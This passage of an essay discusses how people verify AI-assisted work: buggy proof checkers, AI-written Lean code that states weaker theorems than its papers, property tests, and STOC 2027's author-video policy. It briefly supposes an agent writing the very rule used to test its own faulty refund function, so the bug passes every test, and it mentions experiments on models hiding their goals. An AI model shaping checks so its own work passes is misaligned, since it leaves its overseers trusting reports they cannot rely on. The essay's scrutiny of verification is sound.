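The checking program itself might be faulty. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. The usual protection is to run several independently written checkers and hope they don't share a bug. People choose a second reviewer with different blind spots for the same reason. Breitner went further and wrote a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

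"Checked in Lean" can mean much less when nobody compares the theorem stated in the code with the one in the paper. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, warns that readers should run tests before relying on such AI-written code. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the post reports that in about 38 of 290 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a hurried reader could easily assume it did.

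### Work with no formal statement

The programmer's colleague could partly check the refund function this way by writing a rule, such as "the shop never refunds more postage than the customer paid", and having a program test the function against it on thousands of invented orders. That could expose the double refund even if nobody had thought of a return in two parcels, as long as the program can invent one. But if the colleague asked the agent for the rule and it wrote "refund the postage on every returned parcel", the faulty function would pass every test.

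For many other kinds of work, nobody can write such a rule. A computer can confirm that every quotation in a briefing appears in its source, but it can't confirm that the briefing is fair. Researchers can rerun an experiment on whether a model hides its goals, but someone still has to judge how much the result reveals about a stronger model. People who assess a model's safety therefore can't rely on the kind of certificate that Alpöge's proof received.

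Even a complete certificate doesn't explain the proof, so mathematicians could be sure that the theorem was true well before they could explain why. Two days after the release, Rubinstein had used three AI tools to write a 265-page draft that explains the argument for human readers. The draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms but does not fully prove any of them.

### Explaining the work on video

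STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has begun to test whether authors understand what they submit. The organisers write in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI tools make it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. They worry about authors who give talks at the conference but can't answer basic questions about their own results.

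Every paper submitted to STOC 2027 needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes. The conference's *Author Video Instructions* require at least one author to appear in it and explain the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides and organise the talk, but not to present it. They can't use the video to correct an error or supply a missing proof. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

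The rule is aimed at a co-producer who accepted each step of a proof as the AI produced it and mistook her agreement for understanding. She may find it hard to talk for 25 minutes about why the key step works and how earlier attempts failed. Having to give the talk might also make her study the proof more closely before submitting it and find an error.

However, the presenter could learn a script that an AI wrote, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask a question. If the paper has several authors, the video shows only what the presenter understands. An author could also understand the main idea without having checked the details, and so give an excellent talk about a proof with a gap in it. And a nervous speaker might lose a place at the conference even though the paper is correct.

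The organisers call the new policies experiments, and STOC will not announce its decisions until February 2027, so it is too early to know how well the videos work. Watching a 25-minute video for each of the 1,665 papers on STOC's public list of submissions would take almost 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 programme committee members.

A reviewer who watches the video before reading the paper starts with the author's view of what matters, so he risks the same problem that the programmer's summary caused. He would do better to read the paper first and note his doubts. A live conversation would be a harder test than a recording, though the reviewer would have to think of the right questions. If the programmer's colleague asked her what happens when an order comes back in two parcels, she would have to work out the answer on the spot and would probably find the bug.
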